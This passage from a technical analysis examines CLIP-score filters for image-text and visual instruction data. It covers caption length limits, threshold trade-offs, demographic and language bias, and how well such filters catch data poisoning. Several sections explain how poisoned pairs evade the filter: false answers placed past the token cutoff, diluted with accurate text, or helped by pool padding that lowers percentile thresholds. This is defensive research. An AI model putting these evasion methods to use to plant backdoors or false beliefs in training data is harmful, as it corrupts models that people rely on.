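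Several other drops in the table are also hard to attribute to the filter. It removed none of MP-Nav's poisons, but attack success still fell by 12.7 points. In another test of the same attack, removing clean examples at random lowered success by 18 points. Text-Guided Backdoor's success rate fell by 47.7 points after the filter caught 9.1% of its poisons, but its rate without any filter averaged 34% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Patch Backdoor's success rate fell by 37.5 points after the CLIP-score filter and by 62.5 points after a different detector that found only 4.8% of the poisons. The changes after filtering on that attack are all multiples of 12.5 points, as they would be if the test had only eight cases.

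## Why are CLIP scores noisy on long generated dialogues?

An alt-text is usually a phrase or a sentence. Visual instruction tuning uses much longer texts, often several model-written questions and answers about one image, and many of the answers give advice or explanations instead of describing the image. CLIP's text encoder processes only about the first 60 words, so a false statement after that point has no effect on the score, and one near the start may have very little.

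### One image, several questions and answers

A typical example is LLaVA-Instruct, the dataset behind the first LLaVA model. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) made it with a text-only version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. For each COCO photograph, GPT-4 received five short captions and a list of the objects with their positions, but not the image itself, and wrote as if it were looking at the picture. The dataset has 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to questions that need reasoning.

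One photograph shows people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. The sample conversation has three short questions about the type of vehicle, where it is parked and what the people are doing, and is 63 words long with the answers. The detailed description is 169 words long and covers the people, the bags, a bicycle and the cars nearby. In the reasoning example, the question is what challenges the people face, and the answer is about how to fit everything into the car.

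Other conversations can be much longer, because Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for questions about background knowledge and allowed answers of several paragraphs.

In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) measured caption lengths across several datasets in CLIP tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The original CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens.

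| Dataset | Average caption, in tokens | Largest share that fits in 77 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (short captions) | 13.5 | All |
| Flickr30k (short captions) | 15.8 | All |
| Urban1k (street scenes) | 131.4 | 59% |
| DOCCI | 141.5 | 54% |
| ShareGPT4V (machine-written) | 168.6 | 46% |
| DCI | 174.2 | 44% |

These are all captions. A dialogue that covers a picture in the same detail also includes the questions, so it would be longer still.

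### Text after the limit has no effect

Two of the 77 tokens mark the start and end of the text. The usual solution for longer texts is to cut off the excess, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did in the tests reported in *Long-CLIP*.

By a rough count, the cut in the 169-word description comes just after the first paragraph. The score would reflect the SUV and the three people, but not the backpacks, the suitcases, the bicycle or the other cars. The 63-word conversation would just fit within the limit.

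CLIP's text encoder processes at most 77 tokens, or 31% of a 250-token dialogue. Suppose such a dialogue is about a photograph of a car, and the last answer falsely claims that the brakes on this model often fail. That answer never reaches the encoder. The pair would get the same score if the answer were true or unrelated to the car, so no threshold can separate these cases.

### The opening counts most

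Even within the limit, later words have less influence. Zhang and colleagues collected 200 similar photographs of city scenes and had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write a long caption for each. They then gave CLIP more and more of each caption and measured how often it ranked the correct match first. Accuracy rose very slowly after the first 20 tokens, so they put CLIP's effective length at no more than 20 tokens. They attribute this to CLIP's mostly short training texts, which gave the parameters for later positions little training.

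The slowdown could also occur because long captions usually open with a summary of the picture and the remaining sentences add less information. To test whether position itself matters, Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of DOCCI captions, 46.6 tokens on average, and put between one and five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. This moves the original words to later positions but, in an average caption, keeps them within CLIP's limit. Retrieval got worse for all four types of encoder tested, including OpenAI's CLIP. Swapping the two original sentences also made retrieval worse for all four.

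Accuracy kept rising slowly beyond 20 tokens, so a false statement at token 50 can still affect the score, but probably less than the same statement at token 5.

This is a bigger problem for dialogues than for captions, because a dialogue opens with a question or request instead of a summary. LLaVA-Instruct's detailed descriptions, for example, follow requests such as "Describe the following image in detail", which suit any photograph. If a filter scores the request together with the answer, words that carry no information about the image occupy the most influential positions, much like the added sentences in the DOCCI test.

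Retraining on long captions doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Long-CLIP, an encoder built for longer texts, lost 17.1% in retrieval performance when Lavoie and colleagues removed the opening sentence of each caption.

### Sound answers about things the picture doesn't show

Almost half of LLaVA-Instruct consists of reasoning examples, and much of a good answer to a reasoning question may describe things the image doesn't show. In one demonstration, a user showed the trained LLaVA model a photograph of a pier on a mountain lake and asked what a visitor should be cautious about. The answer covered sudden weather changes, overloading the pier, wildlife and local fishing regulations. This is reasonable advice, but the photograph doesn't show a storm or any regulations.

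A training example in this style would probably score lower than a plain description of the lake, although nothing is wrong with the example. A filter that drops the lowest-scoring examples would then remove many of those that teach a model to give advice or explain something.

Poisoned texts can contain the same kind of material. The texts for the healthy-food task in *Shadowcast* explain why a meal is healthy and, where appropriate, mention protein and vitamins. Such a text may score low because of the nutritional explanation, which an honest answer about a meal could also contain.

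The opposite problem is dilution. The encoder compresses the whole text into a single vector, so one false statement in a long text may barely change the score. *SPECS* (2025), which introduces a scoring method for long captions, tested how CLIP's score reacts to a single added detail, using 7,805 images with captions that fit within 77 tokens. Adding a correct detail raised the score in 62.6% of cases, and adding a phrase from another image's caption lowered it in only 68.3%.

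Those phrases came from randomly chosen images, so they are easy to recognize as irrelevant. When Kargi and colleagues added plausible false details to short descriptions, CLIP scored the shorter, true text higher only about a third of the time. A false answer in a poisoned dialogue is more likely to resemble these plausible details, because the attacker wants it to look normal.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

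A filter can avoid the 77-token limit by scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results. Suppose a dialogue has nine accurate sentences that each score 0.28 and one false sentence that scores 0.18:

average = (9 × 0.28 + 0.18) / 10 = 0.27

The dialogue passes a threshold of 0.26. A tenth sentence about a completely different subject, scoring 0.15, would only lower the average to 0.267. The dialogue would fail if that sentence scored below 0.08.

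If one sentence scores d below the others in a dialogue of n sentences, the average falls by d/n. Here d is 0.10 and the accurate sentences are 0.02 above the threshold, so the dialogue fails only if it has fewer than five sentences. An attacker can therefore hide a false sentence by adding accurate ones.

The filter could instead use the lowest sentence score. In this table, which also uses invented scores, this minimum rule drops a dialogue if any sentence scores below 0.20.

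| Dialogue | Average | Lowest score | Average rule (0.26) | Minimum rule (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine accurate descriptions at 0.28, one false sentence at 0.18 | 0.270 | 0.18 | Keeps | Drops |
| Nine accurate descriptions at 0.28, one sentence of good advice at 0.17 | 0.269 | 0.17 | Keeps | Drops |
| Five accurate descriptions at 0.28, five sentences of good advice at 0.17 | 0.225 | 0.17 | Drops | Drops |

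The average rule keeps the only dialogue with a false sentence and drops an accurate one. The minimum rule drops the dialogue with the false sentence, but it also drops both accurate ones.

The minimum rule also rejects a larger share of clean dialogues as they get longer. If each clean sentence has a 5% chance of scoring below the cutoff, independently of the others, a clean dialogue of ten sentences has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance of failing, or about 40%. For twenty sentences, the chance is about 64%. Reducing the ten-sentence risk to 5% would require a cutoff low enough to flag only about 0.5% of clean sentences, and that cutoff would miss more false ones.

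Splitting the text removes context that some sentences need. "They are all working together" is unclear without the earlier sentence that identifies "they", and an answer may be just "Yes". Scoring each answer together with its question restores some of the context but also brings back generic wording. The false sentence may also not have the lowest score, because CLIP is often insensitive to wrong attributes and negation.

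### Agreement with people on long captions

Several studies have compared CLIP scores with human judgements of long captions. The captions are detailed and written by models, so they resemble instruction data more closely than alt-text does. However, they contain no questions and little background knowledge.

In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected 32,246 human ratings of captions from ten models, with captions averaging more than 100 words. People rated each caption's relevance, which covers wrong objects, attributes and relationships, and its descriptiveness, or how thoroughly it covers the image. The team compared these ratings with the usual CLIPScore and a version averaged over sentences, both based on ViT-L/14. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation like Spearman's. A negative value means that the two rankings tend to disagree.

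| | Relevance, test set A | Relevance, test set B | Descriptiveness, test set A | Descriptiveness, test set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, whole caption | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.273 |
| CLIPScore, sentence average | 0.115 | 0.275 | −0.086 | 0.128 |
| Human performance | 0.466 | 0.526 | 0.561 | 0.489 |

Relevance is the more useful rating for judging a filter because it measures errors. Sentence averaging improved agreement on relevance in one test set but reduced it in the other, so it is not a reliable fix. It reduced agreement on descriptiveness in both, possibly because averaging does not reward a caption for covering more of the picture. It also took about eight times as long per caption.

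*SPECS* compared scores with human ratings of five captions for each of 100 images. CLIPScore's Pearson correlation with the ratings was only 0.22. BLEU-4, an older measure that ignores the image and counts the word sequences a caption shares with a human-written reference, reached 0.34. That reference gives BLEU-4 an advantage that a dataset filter normally lacks. CLIPScore performed reasonably well on captions of fewer than 60 tokens, and the paper recommends using CLIP only for those.

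*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst result. Its annotators made more than 6,000 comparisons, each between two detailed captions of the same image, and either chose the better caption or called a tie.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% |
| Prefer the longer caption | 58.5% |
| Another annotator | 68.3% |

CLIPScore did no better than guessing. If annotators call a tie in a share t of the comparisons and the remaining wins are evenly split, random choices with the same share of ties agree with them at a rate of

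t² + (1 − t)² / 2

This is never lower than one third, whatever the value of t.

When the two captions came from models of very different quality, people found the choice easier, but CLIPScore's agreement with them fell to 26.6%. Its ranking of models correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.57). This suggests that CLIPScore tends to score weaker captions higher, and length may be part of the reason. Annotators often chose the longer caption, even though Cheng and colleagues had told them to focus on quality, while CLIP may give higher scores to shorter, simpler text.

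These comparisons are a stricter test than a filter needs to pass to remove unrelated text. Both captions usually cover the image's main content, and annotators also rewarded useful detail, so CLIP could have a low agreement rate here and still detect text about the wrong picture.

The original CLIP can often match a long caption to the right image. On Urban1k, which has 1,000 street scenes with long captions, *SPECS* reports that CLIP ranked the correct image first for 47.1% of the captions, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A CLIP score could therefore still reveal that a dialogue is attached to the wrong photograph, provided that the dialogue's opening describes the photograph it came from. The score is much less useful for finding one wrong statement in a dialogue that is otherwise about the right picture.

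### CLIP score as a selector of instruction data

Researchers also use CLIP scores to choose a small part of an instruction dataset, hoping to train a good model at lower cost. Lee, Li and Hwang (2024) compared this with random selection in *Concept-skill Transferability-based Data Selection for Large Vision-Language Models*, which introduces their own method, COINCIDE. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on either the examples with the highest CLIP scores or a random sample of the same size, then averaged the results over several benchmarks. In the table, 100% is the performance of a model trained on the full dataset.

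| Dataset and model size | Share kept | Highest CLIP scores | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 data, 7 billion parameters | 20% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 data, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 90.7% | 94.0% |
| Vision-Flan, 7 billion parameters | 16.7% | 81.7% | 94.2% |

Random selection won in all three comparisons. *ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 91.2% and 95.8% for the LLaVA-1.5 data, but these baseline results come from the COINCIDE paper, so they aren't independent confirmation.

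The effect varied between benchmarks. For the smaller model trained on LLaVA-1.5 data, CLIP-score selection led to 51.4% accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about objects and their relationships, compared with 58.9% for random selection. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, CLIP-score selection did slightly better than random selection, scoring 85.3 against 84.7.

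Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to a narrower mix of tasks. The LLaVA-1.5 data covers 12 tasks and Vision-Flan covers 191, and each task has its own typical range of scores. Taking the highest-scoring examples from the whole dataset therefore selects many from a few tasks and few from the others. When the team counted the examples selected from Vision-Flan, most of those chosen by existing methods came from only a few tasks.

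Other selection methods have this problem too. All seven existing methods in the comparison, including CLIP-score selection, did worse than random selection on the smaller model's LLaVA-1.5 data. On Vision-Flan, however, CLIP-score selection did the worst of the seven.

Keeping the top fifth of a dataset is also very different from dropping the bottom 5%. These results are evidence against using the CLIP score to rank instruction data by quality, but they don't show that a light filter would do the same damage.

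Lee and colleagues' selector scored each image against its instruction, meaning the question or request. The CLIP-score baselines in *Filter Images First, Generate Instructions Later* (2025) and *DICS* (2026) do the same, so the answer has no effect on the score. For example, Wu and colleagues identify the question "Is the door open?" with the answer "Yes" as a low-value training example. Changing the answer to "No" would not change the similarity between the image and the question. Anyone who reuses such a selector to check for poisoning would therefore not be checking the answer, which is the part of the example that the model learns to produce.

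### No direct test on poisoned dialogues

None of these studies measured how many planted false answers a CLIP-score filter removes from multi-turn dialogues. *Shadowcast* used single detailed descriptions as its clean data, and the long-caption studies measured agreement with human ratings, not the share of poisoned pairs a filter catches.

Li and colleagues report low recall for attacks on vision-language models, which we would expect from truncation and dilution. But weak transfer between encoders, or false text about a closely related subject, could also cause low recall, so we can't tell from these results how much of the problem comes from text length.

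A direct test could place the same false statement at different points in dialogues of different lengths. If the filter caught the statement before the 77-token cutoff but not after it, truncation would be the main cause. If recall also fell as more accurate text was added within the limit, dilution would be part of the problem. The test would also need to count ordinary mistakes, because Lee and colleagues note that public instruction datasets already contain wrong answers about images. A filter that flagged one of those would have found a real error, but not an attack.

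## What does it cost to raise or lower the threshold?

A higher threshold removes more mismatched pairs, but it also discards good ones and leaves less data to train on. In most tests on web pairs, accuracy was highest when the filter kept about 30% to 40% of the pool, and the best fraction was larger when training ran longer. A threshold that improves accuracy can still weaken security, because if poisoned pairs score well, strict filtering makes them a larger share of the dataset.

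### Accuracy rises, then falls

Gadre and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on a pool of 128 million image–text pairs from the web. Every model was trained on 128 million samples, so pairs in smaller datasets were repeated more often. The table gives the average score on DataComp's 38 tests, in percent, for each filtered dataset and for a random sample of the same size.

| Share kept | Threshold, ViT-L/14 | Highest CLIP scores | Random pairs |
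|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 90% | 0.129 | 26.6 | – |
| 75% | 0.160 | 28.5 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 0.203 | 31.5 | 25.2 |
| 40% | 0.222 | 32.7 | – |
| 30% | 0.243 | 32.8 | – |
| 20% | 0.266 | 32.2 | – |
| 10% | 0.295 | 27.7 | 20.0 |
| 3% | 0.334 | 16.0 | – |
| 1% | 0.364 | 10.9 | 9.0 |

The last column shows the effect of having less data. Removing a random half of the pool makes little difference, while removing a random 90% lowers performance by 5.8 points. Keeping the 10% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores only just makes up for that loss, and a model trained on the top 3% does far worse than one trained on the whole pool.

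The average stays within 0.6 points of the best result when the filter keeps between 20% and 40% of the pairs. Outside that range, filtering too strictly lowers the average more than filtering too loosely. Compared with keeping 30%, keeping 10% loses 5.1 points and keeping 50% loses 1.3. When the right threshold is uncertain, a lower one is therefore safer, at least for accuracy.

Newer selection methods don't always beat a simple CLIP-score filter. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) selected DataComp pairs by how informative their text or image was, and this alone did no better.

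An upper limit on the CLIP score, meant to catch images optimized to score above any genuine pair, has little effect on model performance, though an attacker can evade it. Gadre and colleagues kept the top 30% of the pool by ViT-B/32 score, except for the highest-scoring 1%, 2% or 5% of the pool. Across their two smallest pools, removing those pairs changed average performance by between −0.8 and +0.3 points, with no clear pattern.

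### The LAION recipe is more than a threshold

Gadre and colleagues' smallest pool seems to show that LAION's filter is nearly useless.

| Filter on a pool of 12.8 million pairs | Pairs kept | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 million | 13.2 |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 | 3.8 million | 17.3 |
| Top 30% by ViT-B/32 | 3.8 million | 16.7 |
| LAION-2B recipe | 1.3 million | 13.3 |

On ViT-B/32, LAION's 0.28 threshold keeps almost the same pairs as the top 30%, but the recipe's English-only rule then removes about two thirds of them, so the threshold is not to blame for the result in the last row.

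The small size of the resulting dataset probably explains most of the 3.4-point gap. Keeping the top 10% on ViT-B/32, with captions in any language, also leaves 1.3 million pairs and averages only 12.6. The same recipe leaves enough data in a larger pool, and the gap falls from 4.6 points at 128 million pairs to 2.6 at 1.28 billion and 0.2 at 12.8 billion.

### Longer training favours a lower threshold

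In DataComp's standard setup, training on the top 30% of pairs uses each pair about three times, while training on only the top 10% uses each pair ten times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) varied the length of training on the 128-million-pair pool and found that the best threshold changed with training length.

The paper's LAION-style filter kept about 10% of the pool. After 128 million training samples, it beat no filtering by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tests. Its lead then shrank, and beyond 450 million samples the unfiltered pool did better. By that point, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times. An ordinary CLIP-score filter on ViT-L/14 showed the same trend. In the shortest training run, 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. In the longest, 640 million samples, the order was reversed.

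To explain this, the paper models the error after n samples as

y = a·nᵇ + d

where a, b and d are constants fitted to the results. The exponent b is negative, and better data makes it more negative, so the error falls faster. The paper assumes that repetition weakens the exponent:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats that halves the exponent, not CLIP's temperature. Suppose a strictly filtered set has b = −0.2 and τ = 5, while the pairs just below the threshold have b = −0.1. After five repeats, the strict set's exponent has weakened to −0.1, the same as that of the pairs below the threshold. From then on, adding a new pair from below the threshold improves the model more than repeating one from the strict set.

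Gadre and colleagues also trained some models for ten times the usual number of samples, which gives a second test of the idea.

| Pool | Training samples | No filter | Top 30% by ViT-B/32 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 12.8 million | 13.2 | 16.7 | 3.5 |
| 12.8 million | 128 million | 19.6 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| 128 million | 128 million | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| 128 million | 1.28 billion | 38.3 | 43.0 | 4.7 |

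Longer training reduced the benefit of filtering in both pools. After longer training on the smaller pool, keeping the top 30% of pairs by ViT-L/14 score gave an average of 18.8, less than the 19.6 without filtering. Keeping the top 40% gave the best average, 20.7.

The model saw each filtered pair about 33 times in both long runs, yet the filter still helped a lot in the larger pool, so filtering doesn't stop helping after a fixed number of repeats. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* suggests that pairs in a larger set may stay useful through more repeats because contrastive training compares every image with other pairs' texts, and a set ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons.

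The best threshold also fell with longer training when a different encoder, one trained specifically for filtering, produced the scores. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues got the best results by keeping 20% of the 128-million-pair pool with standard training and 30% with ten times as much training.

Dataset publishers can't know how long their users will train. LAION's releases leave out the pairs below the threshold, so users can apply a stricter filter but not a looser one. DataComp publishes the whole pool with its scores, so users can do either.

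### Whose pairs does the filter remove?

An average over 38 tests gives little information about which pairs a threshold removes. *Who's in and who's out?* applied the top-30% ViT-L/14 filter to DataComp's smallest pool and measured how often it kept different kinds of pairs.

| Kind of pair | Share kept |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English text | 48% |
| Text in other languages | about 20% |
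| Text that mentions "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Image with one face, grouped as male | 28% |
| Image with one face, grouped as female | 25% |
| Pair from a website with adult, violent or extremist content | 25% |

The figure for other languages follows from the first two rows, since English made up 35.5% of a random sample of 100,000 texts. If 48% of those pass and 30% of all texts do, then

(0.30 − 0.355 × 0.48) / 0.645 = 0.20

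English's share therefore grows from about a third of the pool to 57% of the filtered data. OpenAI trained CLIP mostly on English text, so a low score for a Turkish caption may mean only that the encoder can't represent its meaning.

The seemingly small difference between male and female faces widens an existing gap. Face-analysis software found 42.1% more male than female faces in the sample before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The filter also removed more images of older women and younger men than of their counterparts. Texts with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than texts with other identity words.

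These groups come from keyword searches and from software that guesses gender and age, sometimes wrongly. The audit also doesn't prove that CLIP reacts to the identity itself, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text. The pairs are missing from the filtered dataset in either case.

The CLIP score isn't a safety check, as the last row of the table shows, because an explicit caption can accurately describe an explicit image. Stock-photo websites had by far the highest pass rate of any website category, although many of their images are for sale under licence.

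Raising the threshold makes the language imbalance worse, but most of the shift toward English has already happened at 0.28. Calculating from the dataset sizes that Gadre and colleagues report for ViT-B/32, their stricter language detector classifies roughly 20% of captions in the pool as English, 34% of those scoring above 0.28 and 36% of those above 0.30. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 would therefore restore very little of the original mix.

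Losses like these barely show up on standard benchmarks. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used ViT-L/14 to select 5 billion English pairs from a collection of 100 billion. They compared these with 5 billion random English pairs to control for size and language. Training on the CLIP-filtered pairs gave better results on tests centred on Western countries and worse results on tests of cultural diversity.

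The same team measured the value of extra data without a quality filter. They trained one model once through 100 billion pairs and another ten times through 10 billion pairs. The first identified where photographs of household objects came from with 41.7% accuracy, against 35.9% for the second. On the usual Western-centred benchmarks, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs brought no statistically significant gain. A builder who judged the data by ImageNet alone would conclude that the discarded 90 billion pairs had little value.

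LAION-2B's language rule has a similar drawback. *No Filter* (2024) found that training only on English text improved results on ImageNet and COCO but lowered accuracy on images from low-income and non-Western households.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the rejected pairs were bad. They translated all 128 million captions in the pool into English, scored the pairs again and kept the highest-scoring ones. Only about two thirds of the images were also in the set selected with the original captions. The new set raised the average over DataComp's tests from 35.0% to 35.9%. When the team kept the top 30% from each ranking, accuracy on everyday objects photographed around the world was 4.2 points higher on average with the translated captions, and 5.5 points higher for images from Africa.

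The gain came from images that the filter had previously rejected because of the language of their captions, not from better wording. Translating the captions of the original selection without choosing new images lowered the average to 33.1%. Scoring a translation recovers the rejected images more selectively than lowering the threshold, which would recover some of them but also let in unrelated English text.

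### What a stricter filter does to the poison rate

Suppose a pool has 1,000,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are poisoned, a rate of 0.1%. A filter that keeps the top 30% leaves 300,000 pairs. If the poisons score like clean pairs, 300 of them remain and the rate is still 0.1%. If every poison scores above the threshold, all 1,000 remain and the rate rises to 0.33%. In general,

new rate = old rate × (share of poisons kept / share of pool kept)

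The poisoning rate falls only if the filter removes a larger share of the poisoned pairs than of the whole pool. A filter that keeps the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score must therefore remove more than 70% of the poisoned ones.

| Share of pool kept | Poisons left if they score like clean pairs | Poison rate | Poisons left if all score above the threshold | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 0.10% |
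| 95% | 950 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 0.20% |
| 30% | 300 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 0.33% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 1.00% |

The filter works as intended on poisons whose text is about the wrong subject. If keeping only the top 30% of pairs removed 95% of these poisons, 50 would remain among 300,000 pairs, a rate of 0.017%. But in tests, dropping only the lowest 5% of pairs already catches most of them, so a stricter filter adds little.

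The rate matters because training length is usually fixed. If a model trains on 1,000,000 samples, 1,000 of them are poisoned without a filter, and about 3,300 are poisoned when all the poisons survive a top-30% cut. When the poisons score like clean pairs, about 1,000 samples are still poisoned, but they consist of 300 different pairs repeated about three times each. That may weaken the attack, since repeated examples lose value, though none of these studies measured this.

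An attack on a single subject can benefit even more. Suppose the pool has 2,000 genuine pairs about one kind of building and 100 poisoned ones, so 4.8% of the pairs on that subject are poisoned. If the filter keeps 30% of the genuine pairs and all the poisoned ones, the poisoned share rises to 14%. If most of the genuine captions are in languages that CLIP handles poorly and only 20% of the genuine pairs pass, the share rises to 20%. The subjects that lose the most genuine data to the filter may therefore be the easiest to poison. This is an inference from the pass rates, and none of these studies tested it with an attack.

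### Fixed and percentile thresholds

A percentile threshold, such as the top 30%, carries over to another encoder more easily than a fixed one, such as 0.28, but adding low-scoring pairs to the pool lowers the score needed to pass. Suppose an attacker adds 500,000 very low-scoring pairs of unrelated text to a pool of 1,000,000. The top 30% now contains 450,000 pairs, all from the original pool, so the filter keeps the best 45% of the original pairs instead of the best 30%. If the original scores were distributed like DataComp's on ViT-B/32, the threshold would fall from 0.281 to about 0.255, and a pair that scored 0.27 would now pass. The same thing can happen without an attacker if next year's crawl is noisier than this year's.

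With clean data, a top-30% filter has the opposite problem, because it discards 70% of a carefully captioned collection however good the captions are. A poisoned pair's rank also depends on the collection. A pair that scores 0.27 on ViT-B/32 ranks in the top 40% of DataComp's pool, but it would rank in the lower half of a collection with a median of 0.30.

Fixed thresholds work poorly on data from mixed sources, because each source has its own typical score. Gadre and colleagues measured the average ViT-B/32 score of four datasets, then trained a model on 5 million pairs from each.

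| Source | Average CLIP score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (stock photographs) | 0.314 | 21.0% |
| CC12M (web alt-text) | 0.306 | 27.8% |
| RedCaps (posts from Reddit) | 0.281 | 26.8% |
| YFCC15M (a public photo collection) | 0.262 | 22.6% |

A threshold of 0.28 would probably remove more of RedCaps than of Shutterstock, although the model trained on RedCaps did better on this test. Four sources are too few to establish a trend, and YFCC15M came last when the team averaged ImageNet with several harder variants. Still, the average CLIP score didn't rank the sources by usefulness. Keeping the same top percentage of each source would avoid this bias, but it assumes that every source has the same proportion of good pairs.

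A fixed threshold can keep or remove an entire set of synthetic data. *SD-MAR* reports a highest CLIP score of 0.27 between edited image and prompt for a set of 937 images edited to change the emotion. The project's threshold of 0.15 removed none of them, while LAION's threshold of 0.28 would have removed them all.

### Why a caption threshold doesn't suit dialogues

Switching from captions to dialogues changes the scores even with the same encoder. Gadre and colleagues used CLIP to answer questions about images by scoring each possible answer together with its question. They note that CLIP models perform poorly on this task, possibly because such text differs from the captions in their training data. A low score can therefore reflect the format of the text instead of a mismatch with the image.

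A threshold that removes few clean captions can remove many clean dialogues. Suppose, using invented scores that follow bell curves, that clean captions average 0.30 and clean dialogues average 0.25, both with a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold of 0.234 then removes 5% of the clean captions and 34% of the clean dialogues.

A percentile cutoff sets how many dialogues are removed, but it can still remove far more of one kind than another. Suppose half the dialogues are plain descriptions with an average CLIP score of 0.28, the other half are advice with an average of 0.22, and both have a standard deviation of 0.03. Dropping the lowest 5% overall removes about 10% of the advice and almost none of the descriptions, so a false statement inside a description would nearly always pass the filter.

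A separate threshold for each type of text would correct this imbalance. To set one, a builder could score a sample of dialogues that people have checked and choose the value that rejects an acceptable share. With 1,000 clean dialogues of one type, a measured false-positive rate of 5% would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The builder can measure poison recall only on dialogues with known false statements.

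## Which other encoders and checks do better?

Moving the threshold can't help when the score is wrong, so researchers have also tried changing what the filter computes. TraceGuard, which compares each pair with the rest of the dataset, has by far the best results against poisoning, though they depend heavily on its encoder. Most other remedies fix only one weakness of the CLIP score, such as its limit on text length.

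### Encoders for longer texts

Long-CLIP raises CLIP's text limit from 77 to 248 tokens. It stretches CLIP's position embeddings, the learned values that mark each token's place in the text, and then fine-tunes the model on long captions. Lavoie and colleagues compared it with newer long-text encoders, including their own DeBias-CLIP. The table shows how often the ViT-L/14 version of each encoder ranked the right image first for a long caption.

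| Encoder | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.1% | 63.0% |
| Long-CLIP | 86.0% | 78.6% |
| FineLIP | 93.9% | 84.4% |
| DeBias-CLIP | 95.2% | 85.6% |

DeBias-CLIP's training includes versions of each caption without the opening summary, so the encoder has to use the later sentences. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of DOCCI captions lowers DeBias-CLIP's score by 3.5 points and Long-CLIP's by 9.7.

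Even a 248-token limit may be too short. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that almost all of its long machine-written captions exceed 77 tokens, and 22% to 40% exceed 248.

Dilution also remains a problem. On DOCCI, Long-CLIP gives matching pairs an average score of 0.320 when it encodes only the first sentence of the caption and 0.308 when it encodes the whole caption, so all the accurate detail after the first sentence lowers the average by only 0.012.

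Newer embedding models handle many more kinds of input. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) describes a model with 9 billion parameters that scores 80.6 on MMEB-v2, the highest on that benchmark, which has 78 tasks on images, videos and documents. Smaller models can also do well. The model in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) is the smallest on the MMEB-v2 leaderboard, and all the models that score higher have around 2 billion parameters or more.

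A reranker processes the text and the image together instead of first compressing each into a single vector. In *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), an embedding model picked the 100 best candidates for each query and a reranker then ranked them. With the largest reranker, the average score on MMEB-v2's retrieval tasks rose from 73.4 to 79.2.

These are promising replacements for CLIP, but the benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the right item from a list. They don't measure how many planted false statements a model would catch at a given threshold.

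### Encoders trained on altered images

Adversarial training addresses feature-space optimization. It fine-tunes an encoder on altered images so that small pixel changes no longer move the embedding far. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used two such methods. One of them, FARE, minimizes

max over small changes δ of ‖F₀(x) − F(x + δ)‖²

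where F₀ is the original image encoder and F is the new one. For each training image x, the method finds the small change that does the most damage, then adjusts F to bring the altered image's embedding back towards the original encoder's embedding of x. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, F still works with CLIP's text encoder. A dataset builder could therefore put it straight into a filter, after choosing a new threshold.

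In one test by Croce and colleagues, the encoders had to decide which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third. A ViT-B/32 model chose correctly 85.1% of the time before FARE training and 91.1% after. When the team altered the third picture to cause errors, the original model's accuracy fell to zero and the new model's to 71.8%. On detecting explicit images, a FARE-trained model stayed close to the original's accuracy of over 90% on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy under attack was 75%, while the competing models fell below 40%.

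Adversarial training barely lowered clean accuracy on these tasks, if at all, but Croce and colleagues note that it usually does lower it, and that both methods reduced performance on other kinds of task. In a CLIP-score filter, such a loss would mean that some good pairs now score too low, which comparing images with images doesn't measure.

A robust encoder also helps with only one of the two kinds of optimized image. It should place the altered cat photograph among cats, so the pair with the aeroplane caption would score low and fail. But it should also place Shadowcast's altered aeroplane among aeroplanes, which match its text, so the harmful pair would pass more easily than before.

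The robust encoder would be more useful against Shadowcast inside the trained model. If it still produced aeroplane features for the altered picture, the model would learn nothing false about cats from the pair. This follows from how the attack works, but Croce and colleagues' image comparisons don't test it.

### A second encoder

A filter could also require a good score from a second, separately trained encoder. The transfer tests showed that this mainly stops attackers who haven't prepared for both encoders. It adds nothing against Shadowcast pairs, which score well on any encoder that the change to the image doesn't affect.

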